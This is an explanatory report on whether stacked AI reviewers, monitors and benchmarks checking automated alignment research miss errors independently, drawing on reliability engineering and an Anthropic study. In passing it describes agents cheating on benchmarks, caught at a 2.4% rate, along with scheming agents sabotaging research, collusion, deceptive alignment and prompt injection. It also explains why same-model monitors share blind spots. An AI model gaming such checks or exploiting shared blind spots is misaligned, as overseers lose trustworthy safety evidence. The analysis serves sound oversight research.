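# Independence assumptions in layered AI checking of safety research

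## How AI systems produce and check safety research

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as their builders and users intend, and how to tell whether they do. Researchers train models to avoid behaviors such as deceiving users, write tests that detect those behaviors, and examine the models' internals to find what causes them. For most of the field's history, people did this work. AI agents, which are language models that can search the web, write and run code, and work for hours without help, now do a growing share of it. When agents do most or all of the work, it is called automated alignment research.

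AI agents produce results faster than people can rerun the experiments, so developers also use AI systems to check the results. They often run several checks on the same work, hoping that one will catch what another misses. This works only to the extent that the checks miss different errors.

### From Agent N to Agent N+1

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sketches a plan that draws on several earlier proposals. It treats AI development as a series of models, or generations, named Agent 0, Agent 1 and so on, each more capable than the last. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers on ways to align Agent N+1. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, which combines all the evidence to estimate how likely Agent N+1 is to be safe. If the estimate is high enough, the developer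 deploys Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2.

The plan assumes that the steps between agents are small enough for Agent N to be able to align Agent N+1. Humans also become steadily less involved in the work. Early on, they set the targets, judge what an experiment implies outside the laboratory, and put the assessment together. Later, the agents propose the research directions and metrics, and increasingly draft the assessment too. Bowkis and colleagues compare the remaining human role to that of a funding body evaluating the results of a grant.

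An agent is scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. A scheming Agent 0 could sabotage everything built on its work, and the plan therefore has to start from an agent that isn't scheming. But the concern here is a different one, unintended error: a flawed experiment, a wrong inference, or a benchmark that measures something other than what its name suggests. An agent with no hidden objective can produce all of these, and checkers with no hidden objective can pass them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such errors could add up to an overconfident safety assessment even when nobody is sabotaging anything. (Their definition also leaves isolated cheating outside scheming, so an agent that games a test for a better score is not scheming on that account alone.)

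### The kinds of check

A check is any step that can reject a piece of research or flag an error in it. Six kinds matter here, and one result may go through several of them.

- Self-review. The agent rereads its own work or hands it to helper agents. The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a pair of case studies, had subagents review their draft papers.
- A fresh copy of the same model. A new session reads the result without the author's memory of producing it, though with all of the author's training.
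- A model from another developer. Many systems stop short of this. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the research and Claude Opus 4.6 criticised it, and both are Anthropic models. Buying in a reviewing tool from outside doesn't settle the matter either, since the tool may run on a model from the author's own developer.
- A panel of AI judges. The reviewing system in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) writes five reviews of each paper, and a language model then merges them in the role of area chair, the person at a conference who weighs the reviews. The reviewer is built on a single model, OpenAI's o4-mini.
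- Executed tests. A program reruns the code, or scores a trained model on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Access to the code and data can change the verdict a good deal. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes 117 agent-written papers that looked polished to reviewers who saw only the manuscript. Once reviewers could inspect the experimental files, none of the 117 reached the bar of a top venue.
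- Human sign-off. A person reads the work and accepts or rejects it. People are a weaker backstop than one might hope: the survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 522 reviewers found, on average, 2.6 of nine major errors.

### Misses, false alarms and how checks combine

A check can miss a real error or raise a false alarm by flagging sound work. Suppose an AI reviewer reads 100 results, of which 20 contain a real error. It flags 15 of those 20 and 4 of the 80 sound ones, making 5 misses and 4 false alarms. The miss rate is the share of real errors that get through, here 5 out of 20, or 25%. Dividing the 5 misses by all 100 results instead would give 5%, which makes the same reviewer look much better. The 522 human reviewers had a miss rate of about 71%.

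Computing a miss rate requires knowing where the errors are, so experimenters plant them. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), for instance, every participant gets the same corrupted paper and codebase and has an hour to find what is wrong. A developer checking new alignment research doesn't know in advance where the errors are.

Checks can be combined in sequence or by vote. In a sequence, any check can reject the work, so an error survives only if every check misses it, but a single false alarm is enough to reject a sound result. In a vote, the majority of a panel decides, so a single false alarm doesn't reject sound work, but an error survives if most of the panel misses it, even if one reviewer catches it.

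Real systems can weigh conflicting reviews poorly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, one outside reviewing tool was lenient, while the other tools and the agents' self-review were far less favourable. The agents gave too much weight to the lenient tool's acceptance and cited it in their final reports. Human experts rejected both of the agents' papers.

If a second reviewer, also with a miss rate of 25%, checks the work after the one in the example, each misses 5 of the 20 errors. The number that both miss can be anything from 0 to 5, so the joint miss rate (the share of real errors that every check in the stack lets through) is between zero and 25%. The reviewers' individual miss rates aren't enough to determine where in that range it falls. If both miss the same five errors, the second reviewer adds only its own false alarms.

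Checks in a stack will sometimes miss the same errors by chance. The overlap is more worrying when it comes from a shared blind spot, a kind of error that every check in the stack systematically misses. Adding another check of the same sort does not help catch these errors. This report therefore examines the thesis that a stack's value comes from the differences between its checks.

### Anthropic's study of August 2026

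The thesis is easier to judge against a real stack. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built one at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They chose ten alignment failures:

- sycophancy, or caving to a user's stated belief
- compliance with jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals
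- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violation
- reward hacking, or exploiting a proxy for the goal in place of what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, they picked a small open model (roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters) with plenty of room to improve. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to train the failure out of it.

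The agents worked in a loop. Each one read a shared survey of the literature and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, chose a training method, and described it in a short paper before there were any results. After an AI monitor approved the code, the method was used to train a model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate evaluator scored the trained model and posted the result for the other agents to see. The loop ran for up to 48 hours per failure and produced 1,601 methods in total.

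The score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

A method's value on a benchmark is the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score (the baseline) and the highest possible score. A value of 0 means no change and 1 means a perfect result. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the values. A geometric mean multiplies the values before taking a root, so a method that leaves even one benchmark at its baseline scores zero overall. The first published version of Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking.

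In the headline result, the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the human experts attempted, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. The 28 experts had on average 2.5 years in AI safety and a paper on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas across these seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. They never saw a score and could not revise, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck alone pushes it upwards. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero, but the scoring rule gives zero if even one benchmark does not move. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. It is decent evidence that agents can search widely and cheaply, but little evidence about who has the better research judgement.

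A smaller experiment in the same paper comes close to the Agent N plan. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to produce training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model by the Epoch Capabilities Index (158 against Sonnet 5's 156). Its best solution used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Both figures come from the audit that Sonnet 5 was optimising against, so the near-tie is weaker evidence than a similar result on a test not used in the optimisation.

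### What each check shares with the agents

The introduction to the first version of the paper contained the claim that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The later version drops "objective" and refers to pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations. The change is fair because people selected the benchmarks, and language models grade the answers on some of them. The researchers inspected roughly 25 examples from each benchmark by hand before admitting it. If one label in twenty were wrong, a random sample of 25 would contain no wrong labels about 28% of the time.

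In the layer of checking closest to the agents, a Claude Opus 4.8 monitor read the code that Claude Opus 4.8 agents had written and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. The monitor was a fresh copy of the agents' model, so it may misjudge the same things they do. After each run, Claude Sonnet 5 scanned the records for cheating and Opus 4.8 reviewed what it had flagged. They confirmed 39 cases among the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. This figure includes only the cheating that the monitors caught, and their miss rate is unknown because there was no set of known cheats to test them on.

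The benchmarks are more distant, and one experiment shows why it helps to use several from different sources. Chen and colleagues had a team of agents work on prompt injection, optimising for a single benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that the team had not optimised for, it widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it, respectively. The researchers then ran three larger teams on jailbreaks, each optimising for a different benchmark, and again almost none of the gain carried over. Rerunning the original benchmark would not have revealed that the prompt injection fix barely worked elsewhere, but testing on benchmarks from other sources did.

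Each failure also had a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top method beat the untrained model on it in all ten cases. This guards well against fitting the test, since the agents could not tailor a method to its items. By design, however, the held-out benchmark shares an assumption with the benchmarks the agents did optimise, because it had to probe the same mechanism behind the failure. In the paper's example, lying under pressure and lying on instruction are different mechanisms, so a method that stops the first but not the second can pass. For power seeking, the held-out set was a different group of games from a benchmark that the agents were already optimising.

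The behavioural audits used Petri, an open-source tool in which an auditor model invents a scenario and converses with the model being tested, and a judge model rates the worst behaviour it sees. The researchers ran audits of one, three and five turns. This was the cleanest test in the main study because they did not use its results to select methods. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, and had also written the literature survey that the agents started from. If it has a skewed idea of what sycophancy looks like, for example, the same skew could enter the methods, the scenarios and the ratings. The results show no sign of this, but an audit run by the same model is poorly suited to detecting it.

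Repeating a method on a larger model, from 1.8 to 4.7 times the size, is the only check that tests whether the fix was a quirk of one small model. The gains held up, but the evaluation used the same held-out benchmarks and the same kind of audit, so a flaw in either would also affect the larger models' results.

Checks can share a blind spot even when no language model is involved. To make sure that safety training had not damaged general ability, the evaluator ran three standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. It rejected a method only if its 95% confidence interval on any test fell entirely below the untrained model's. All ten winning methods passed, although their instruction-following scores all fell, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues explain that with 200 prompts, the test cannot detect a drop smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points. No language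 model grades this test, so the blind spot comes from the test's size and not from training shared with the agents. Any further tests that used the same 200 prompts and the same rule would have the same blind spot.

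## What it means for two checks to fail independently

Two checks fail independently if learning that one of them missed an error doesn't change the chance that the other missed it too. The chance that both miss an error is then the product of their miss rates. For the two reviewers who each miss 25% of errors, this is 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25%. Out of 100 errors, 25 get past the first reviewer, and about 6 of those also get past the second.

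Whether two checks are independent depends on the kind of error. Two reviewers might miss arithmetic slips independently but miss the same badly designed experiments, so a claim of independence means little until someone specifies which errors it covers. The claim also applies only to real errors, and whether the checks raise false alarms independently is a separate question.

### Covariance and phi

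Suppose each check has a record with a 1 for every error it missed and a 0 for every error it caught. The average of the first record is the first check's miss rate, m1, and the average of the second is m2. Multiplying the two records error by error gives a 1 only where both checks missed, so the average of these products is the joint miss rate. The covariance of the records is the average of the products minus the product of the averages, which rearranges to:

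P(both miss) = m1·m2 + covariance

This identity holds for any two checks. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives it for two programs whose failures are completely known. A covariance of zero means the checks fail independently. If the covariance is positive, they miss the same errors more often than they would by chance, and if it is negative, each tends to catch what the other misses.

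A covariance is hard to judge on its own because its possible range depends on the miss rates. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes/no records:

phi = covariance / √(m1(1 − m1) · m2(1 − m2))

Phi is 0 for independent checks and 1 for checks that miss exactly the same errors. For the two reviewers, who each miss 25% of errors, the joint miss rate is 0.0625 + 0.1875 × phi, so a phi of 0.2 raises it from 6.25% to 10%.

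Phi can be small even when the joint miss rate is far higher than independence would predict. If two checks each miss 1% of errors and phi is only 0.1, the joint miss rate is 0.109%, about eleven times the 0.01% that multiplication gives. Phi also can't reach 1 when the miss rates differ. With miss rates of 10% and 40%, its maximum is about 0.41, and at that maximum the weaker check catches none of the errors that the stronger one misses. Anyone reporting phi for a pair of checks should therefore include the joint miss rate.

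### Errors that are hard for every check

Software engineers faced this problem decades before anyone used AI reviewers. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs every version and takes the majority output. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that, contrary to engineers' hopes, programs written by teams in perfect isolation don't necessarily fail independently.

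Their model carries over to checks. Imagine all the checks that a developer could have built by a certain process, and draw two of them at random. For each error x, let the difficulty θ(x) be the share of those possible checks that miss it. Two checks drawn separately both miss x with probability θ(x)². The joint miss rate is the average of θ(x)² over all the errors, and the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance. Since the average difficulty is just the miss rate m,

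P(both miss) = m² + Var(difficulty)

A variance is never negative, so two checks from the same process can't do better on average than independent checks would. They do as well only if every error is equally hard to catch.

For example, suppose that half of all errors are easy, and each check misses them with probability 0.02, while the other half are hard, and each check misses them with probability 0.38. Each check then misses 20% of errors overall. Out of 1,000 errors, the first check misses 10 easy ones and 190 hard ones. The second check misses hardly any of those 10 but about 72 of the 190. The joint miss rate is 0.0724, instead of the 0.04 it would be if the checks failed independently, and the second check misses 36% of the errors the first missed.

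The first check removed nearly all the easy errors, so 95% of the remaining errors are hard. The second check has not become worse, and no information has passed between the two checks. Phi here is only about 0.20.

Checks that miss few errors are not necessarily close to independent. Eckhardt and Lee warn that independence depends on how much difficulty varies between errors, and a low average miss rate doesn't rule out variation. If each check missed each error with probability 0.20, the joint miss rate would be exactly 0.04. At the other extreme, Littlewood and colleagues construct a small example in which all failures fall on 1% of inputs. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs, and two fail together on 0.37%, roughly 110 times the product of their individual failure rates.

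Experiments support the model, at least for programs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test cases, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, Littlewood and colleagues report that three-version systems that needed at least two versions to be right were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some of these systems were less reliable than some single versions.

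*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the exercise with AI agents as the programmers. Across 48 programs, there were 429 coincident failures, about 3.7 times the roughly 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Failures overlapped even between different agents and different programming languages, and many of the faults traced back to a few weaknesses in the specification. Majority voting still reduced failures considerably. These agents were writing code, so the ratio isn't an estimate for AI reviewers of research. But a vague standard for what counts as a sound experiment could plausibly mislead reviewers as the vague specification misled the programmers.

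### Independent given what?

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the checks are independent when the error is held fixed, but dependent over errors in general. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, explain the difference using causal networks, which have an arrow from each cause to its effects. They write about jurors and voters, but their account applies just as well to reviewers who judge whether research is sound.

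Two competent reviewers' verdicts are correlated across a mix of flawed and sound work, because both reviewers respond to whether the work is flawed. This correlation is harmless, and a developer should want it.

The definition at the start of this section corresponds to independence given the truth, which means that among flawed results, one reviewer's verdict gives no further information about the other's. Condorcet's theorem on majority votes usually assumes this version. Dietrich and Spiekermann show that it holds if no verdict influences another and the truth is the only common cause of the verdicts, which is a demanding condition. In their example, sunny weather makes all the jurors more lenient, so even among guilty defendants, one juror's "innocent" verdict makes another's more likely. A polished and confident write-up could make reviewers of research more lenient in the same way.

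Eckhardt and Lee's model treats failures as independent given the difficulty of the item. A broader version holds fixed all common causes, meaning everything that affects more than one verdict, such as the write-up, the instructions and any shared training data. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that the verdicts are then independent as long as none of them causes another. Drawing conclusions about whether the reviewers are right requires holding the truth fixed too. Independence also requires, in that case, that neither the verdicts nor separate influences on them help to determine the truth.

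Independence given all common causes is the easiest version to defend, but it supports much less than it seems to. Suppose that a flaw in shared training data makes two reviewers certain to miss some kind of error. Given that flaw, their misses are independent because certain events can't be correlated, yet the second reviewer is useless for catching that kind of error. A developer can validly multiply miss rates only when the common causes are held fixed, but typically measures rates averaged over many settings of those causes. Averaging reintroduces the covariance, by the same algebra as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

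### Checks built to differ

So far both checks have come from the same process, so whatever is hard for one is hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two come from different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. Then

P(both miss) = mA·mB + Cov(θA, θB)

and the covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. In the earlier example, let method A keep its miss rates of 0.02 on one half of the errors and 0.38 on the other, and let method B have the reverse. Each still misses 20% overall, but the joint miss rate is 0.02 × 0.38, or 0.0076, on both halves. The second check now misses only 3.8% of what the first let through.

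It would be unwise to count on a negative correlation. Littlewood and colleagues mention two sets of experimental data for which the correlation had been computed. It was positive in Knight and Leveson's experiment and negative in another, which Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived. Establishing the negative value took 13 programs from one method and 29 from the other, far more than any real project would have. They see no way at present to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. They claim, more modestly, that using different methods should help on average even when the correlation is positive, provided the methods are equally reliable.

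That proviso matters. Suppose method B misses 60% of the errors that are easy for A and 38% of the ones that are hard for A. The covariance is negative, so by that measure A and B complement each other. But B misses 49% of errors overall, and a developer who chose it only because it differs from A would have a slightly worse stack, since A and B both miss 7.82% of errors, compared with 7.24% for two checks of type A.

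These formulas describe programs that fail on inputs, which is not quite the same as checks that miss errors. *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) extends the approach to techniques for finding faults, which is much closer to checking research. There too, the value of a combination depends on the strength of each technique and the dependence between them.

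### What is mistaken for independence

Developers can call their checks independent for reasons that have little to do with the covariance. One is that the reviewers run in separate context windows, so neither sees the other's reasoning. This prevents one verdict from influencing the other but leaves every common cause of failure in place. Eckhardt and Lee's teams never communicated, yet their failures were dependent.

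Using different vendors removes some common causes of failure. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, point out that agents from two vendors may still reach their data through the same software connector, and a fault there can mislead both. They infer from earlier measurements of AI judges that mixing vendors lowers the correlation without bringing it near zero, though they caution that results from judging text are only indicative for auditing.

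In auditing, independence traditionally means that the auditor has no financial or personal ties to the organisation under audit. This protects against an auditor who finds a problem and keeps quiet, but not against one who misses it. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade auditors separately on their freedom from such ties and on the AI components they share with the system they audit. A regulator could appoint an auditor that has no ties to the developer but uses the developer's own model for the audit.

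Two reviewers can disagree often and still miss the same errors, because their disagreements can come entirely from false alarms. Frequent disagreement is perhaps the most tempting evidence of independence, since a developer can observe it without knowing where the errors are. Suppose 20 of 100 results are flawed, and both reviewers catch the same 16 and miss the same 4. If each also flags 30% of the sound results at random, they will disagree on about 34 of the 100 results. On real errors, however, phi is 1, and the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed.

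### Three pairs of checks

Two copies of one model are the simplest test of the definition. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, the copies miss the same errors, so their joint miss rate equals the miss rate of one copy. But a language model's output is usually somewhat random, so a second run may catch what the first missed. In that case, Eckhardt and Lee's formula applies directly, with θ(x) as the chance that a single run misses error x. A second run helps with errors the model misses only some of the time, where θ(x) is moderate, but does almost nothing about a blind spot, where θ(x) is close to 1.

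Ordinary software shows that running copies of the same program can be worthwhile, but the benefit varies enormously from one kind of error to another. The 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues cites records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. The second copy tolerated 82% of the failures caused by software, because many of them depended on the exact state of the machine at that moment. In another experiment, the chance that a program failed again on a slightly altered input ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault.

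When a copy of a model reviews that model's work, the author has presumably already corrected the errors it noticed. If author and reviewer both have the miss rates in the example of easy and hard errors, the reviewer misses 36% of the errors that the author left in. In a test with errors planted at random from the whole set, the reviewer would miss 20%.

The formula with two difficulty functions applies to two different models trained on the same data. The shared data are a common cause, so we would expect a positive covariance, but its size doesn't follow from the definition alone. Ghanem and Al-Bander represent shared components with a model borrowed from reliability engineering. With some probability, the shared component makes both checks miss an error, and otherwise they miss independently. If that probability is 4.8% and each check otherwise misses an error with a probability of about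 16%, each check misses 20% of errors overall and both miss 7.24%, the same as in the example of easy and hard errors. They add that the zero correlation when nothing is shared is an assumption of the model, since reviewers with no component in common can still find the same errors hard.

If the human reads the AI's summary first, the AI's verdict directly affects the human's. Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem then doesn't apply, and the misses can be dependent even if the two checkers have no common cause except the work itself. This is easy to overlook because the summary can lower the human's own miss rate while raising the joint miss rate. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI misses 20% of errors and the human, reading alone, misses 25%. If the two are independent, the joint miss rate is 5%. Suppose also that reading the summary first leads the human to miss only 5% of the errors the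 AI flagged but 60% of those it didn't. The human's own miss rate then falls from 25% to 16%, but the joint miss rate rises from 5% to 12%.

If the human recorded a verdict before opening the summary, the summary could not directly influence that verdict. The two checks would still not be independent, because the same persuasive paper could mislead both.

### Why comparing pairs is not enough

With three or more checks, the miss rates and pairwise covariances do not determine the joint miss rate. The table gives four cases in which each check misses 200 of 1,000 real errors.

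| Case | Missed by both checks in any pair | Missed by all three |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | 40 | 8 |
| Easy and hard errors | 72 | 27 |
| A shared component | 72 | 52 |
| Three specialists | 40 | 40 |

The second and third cases are the two examples with a joint miss rate of 7.24%. They cannot be distinguished by comparing two checks at a time, but adding a third check leaves almost twice as many errors in one as in the other. As Ghanem and Al-Bander note, a pairwise correlation sets only an upper limit on the share of errors that every such reviewer is certain to miss.

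In the last case, each of the three checks misses 160 errors that both of the others catch, and all three miss the same 40 others. Any two checks therefore share 40 misses, as independence predicts, and phi is zero for every pair. But the third check catches none of the 40 errors that the first two miss, whereas an independent check would have caught 32. This can't happen in Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which a covariance of zero means that all errors are equally hard. It can happen when checks are built by different methods. A developer might assign one check to the code, one to the statistics and one to the citations, but none to whether the benchmark measures the right thing. To find such a gap, the developer has to count the errors that all three checks miss.

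## When the miss rates of successive checks may be multiplied

A developer that has measured the miss rate of each check can rely on multiplying the rates to get the joint miss rate only if the checks' misses are independent. The idea of multiplying them comes from defence in depth, the practice of relying on several protections so that safety survives the failure of some of them.

### The argument, premise by premise

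The argument begins with the premise that no check is perfect. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make this case for alignment techniques. Despite massive efforts, for example, some jailbreaks still work on current models. The next premise is that an error does harm only if it passes every layer, so one rejection is enough to stop it. The last premise, which people often leave unstated, is that the layers fail independently. If all of this holds, the joint miss rate is the product of the separate miss rates:

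P(all miss) = m1 × m2 × … × mk

Dung and Mai compare a single technique that fails with probability 0.01 with ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten fail independently, the probability that they all fail is 10^-10. If they are perfectly correlated, so that each fails exactly when the others do, that probability is 0.1, which is ten times the single technique's.

There is a version of the product rule that needs no independence at all. A developer can always multiply miss rates if it measures each check on the errors that actually reach it:

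P(all miss) = (miss rate of check 1) × (miss rate of check 2 on what check 1 missed) × …

A developer can instead use rates measured on all errors only if the checks are independent. In the earlier example of easy and hard errors, this shortcut would use a miss rate of 20% for the second check instead of the correct 36%. The shortcut also assumes that a check performs as well in a stack as it did when tested alone, and that assumption can fail for different reasons.

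The Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason developed to explain accidents, illustrates the same argument. Each protection is a slice of cheese, and its holes are the conditions in which it fails. As Dung and Mai describe it, accidents normally happen only when the holes in all the slices line up. Suppose that holes take up a tenth of each slice. If their positions are unrelated, about a hundredth of the area is open through two slices and a thousandth through three. But the model doesn't establish that the positions are unrelated. Neighbouring slices of real cheese have holes in nearly the same places, because a single bubble runs through several slices. Similarly, a second reviewer built on the same model as the first may miss many of the same errors.

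### The beta factor

Reliability engineers call it a common cause failure when one cause makes several components fail. Rausand and Lundteigen warn in their lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures can cancel the effect of redundancy. Don Norman's essay *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) gives the hydraulic lines of the DC-10 airliner as an example. The plane had three hydraulic systems with separate pumps, and the aviation community thought it impossible to lose all three, but in 1989 debris from an exploding engine disabled them all.

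In the shared-component model from the previous section, checks miss an error either together or independently. This model is Ghanem and Al-Bander's version of the beta-factor model for AI auditors. The beta factor is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause.

Take three checks that each miss 10% of errors, with a beta factor of 0.1. A tenth of each check's misses, or 1% of all errors, have a common cause and get past all three checks. For each check's overall miss rate to be 10%, it must miss about 9.1% of the remaining errors. The joint miss rate is then

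0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 0.0107

instead of the 0.001 that multiplication gives. The table shows what happens as the stack grows.

| Number of checks | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate if beta is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0182 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0107 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.0100 |

The second check achieves much of the reduction in misses expected under independence. The third removes about 40% of the remaining misses instead of 90%, and later checks have almost no effect. Ghanem and Al-Bander prove that, in general, no number of checks with the same shared component can bring the joint miss rate below the probability of a common-cause miss. That probability is beta times a single check's miss rate, or 0.01 here. Two fully independent checks would also reach 0.01, so they would do as well as an unlimited number of these checks.

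Very small joint miss rates are extremely sensitive to beta. If only one miss in a million had a common cause, Dung and Mai's ten layers would fail together with a probability of about 10^-7, a thousand times higher than if the layers were independent. No realistic test could rule out a beta that small. Butler and Finelli similarly argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming separately written programs fail independently at very high levels of reliability, and that subjective arguments for the assumption aren't strong enough to replace the experiments.

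Safety engineers estimate beta with structured checklists. For an AI auditor from the same model family as the system it audits, Ghanem and Al-Bander use a beta of 0.90, which they state without measuring. If one check misses 10% of errors, then at that beta further checks could lower the combined miss rate to 9% at best. Whether beta is 0.1 or 0.9 therefore affects the combined miss rate far more than whether there are three checks or ten.

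The model is also crude, because it assumes that every common cause disables every check. Analysts of nuclear plants often use more detailed models, such as the alpha-factor model, which estimates separately how often a failure affects two components, three components and so on. If some errors are harder to catch but not impossible, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, each further check still lowers the combined miss rate, but by less than multiplying the individual miss rates would predict.

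### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Redundancy has worked well for hardware because parts often wear out independently. Software fails because someone made a mistake in designing or writing it, not because it wears out. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study by Dave Eckhardt and colleagues, warns that the success of redundant hardware doesn't automatically carry over to software. Language models fail in both ways. A slip that varies from run to run is a little like wear, while a blind spot is more like a design fault.

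The best-known test of independence in software is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave students the same specification for a small anti-missile program, which had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the project with one another and answered their questions by email. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs, and students at the University of California at Irvine wrote eighteen.

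Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already passed several million tests. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from the 28th program's.

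The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, only about 127 inputs with multiple failures would be expected, about 100 standard deviations below the observed number.

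The shared faults do not obviously come from similar backgrounds. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, but rounding makes this fail in borderline cases. Others used the angle formed by three points to check whether they lie on a line, but forgot one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, that show they do. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in the programmers' understanding, not to the specification.

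About half of the faults affected two or more programs. One explanation Knight and Leveson suggest is varying difficulty, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Another is that compilers and tests may more easily remove faults found in only one program, leaving the shared ones behind.

The experiment drew fierce criticism, mostly from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students. They objected that the student programmers had worked casually, that the programs were small and poorly tested, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own experiment, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

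In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults is the wrong test of independence, because quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested whether failures were independent. Knight and Leveson's programs also failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. In the NASA experiment, a team that included one of the critics used 20 programs and also rejected independence.

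Knight and Leveson make the stronger case, but it doesn't show that a better process would leave the overlap unchanged. They say only controlled experiments could settle that, and they limited their conclusion to the one program they had studied. For reviewers of research, the most useful part of the dispute may be their complaint that the UCLA specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results in detail. This made the programs easier to compare but left less room for them to differ. A detailed scoring guide could likewise leave AI reviewers less room to differ.

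The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes new experiments with many versions of a program, which language models can now write cheaply. Cost used to be the main obstacle, but lowering it does not remove the faults that the versions share.

### Seven alignment techniques and their failure modes

Knight and Leveson could count failures because they had a reference program. No such reference exists for whether a technique will keep a future, more capable model safe. Dung and Mai try to assess the overlap by judgement instead. They take seven alignment techniques and ask which of seven conditions, or failure modes, would give each technique a non-negligible chance of failing:

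- a high safety tax, meaning that safety costs so much, usually in performance, that developers may not pay for it
- extreme or sudden gains in capability
- deceptive alignment that appears early in training, where a model pretends to share human goals
- collusion between AI systems
- emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model misbehave widely
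- tasks whose results are not much easier to judge than to produce
- dangerous generalisation from alignment training to new situations

The table gives their verdicts. "Yes" means the technique is prone to the failure mode, and a question mark means they found the case unclear.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability gains | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to judge | Generalisation |
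|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF (training on human ratings) | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF (training on AI ratings) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong (a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate (AIs argue before a human judge) | ? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering (altering a model's internal representations) | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
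| Scientist AI (a system that explains but does not act) | Yes | ? | No | ? | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification (humans split tasks among weaker AIs) | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

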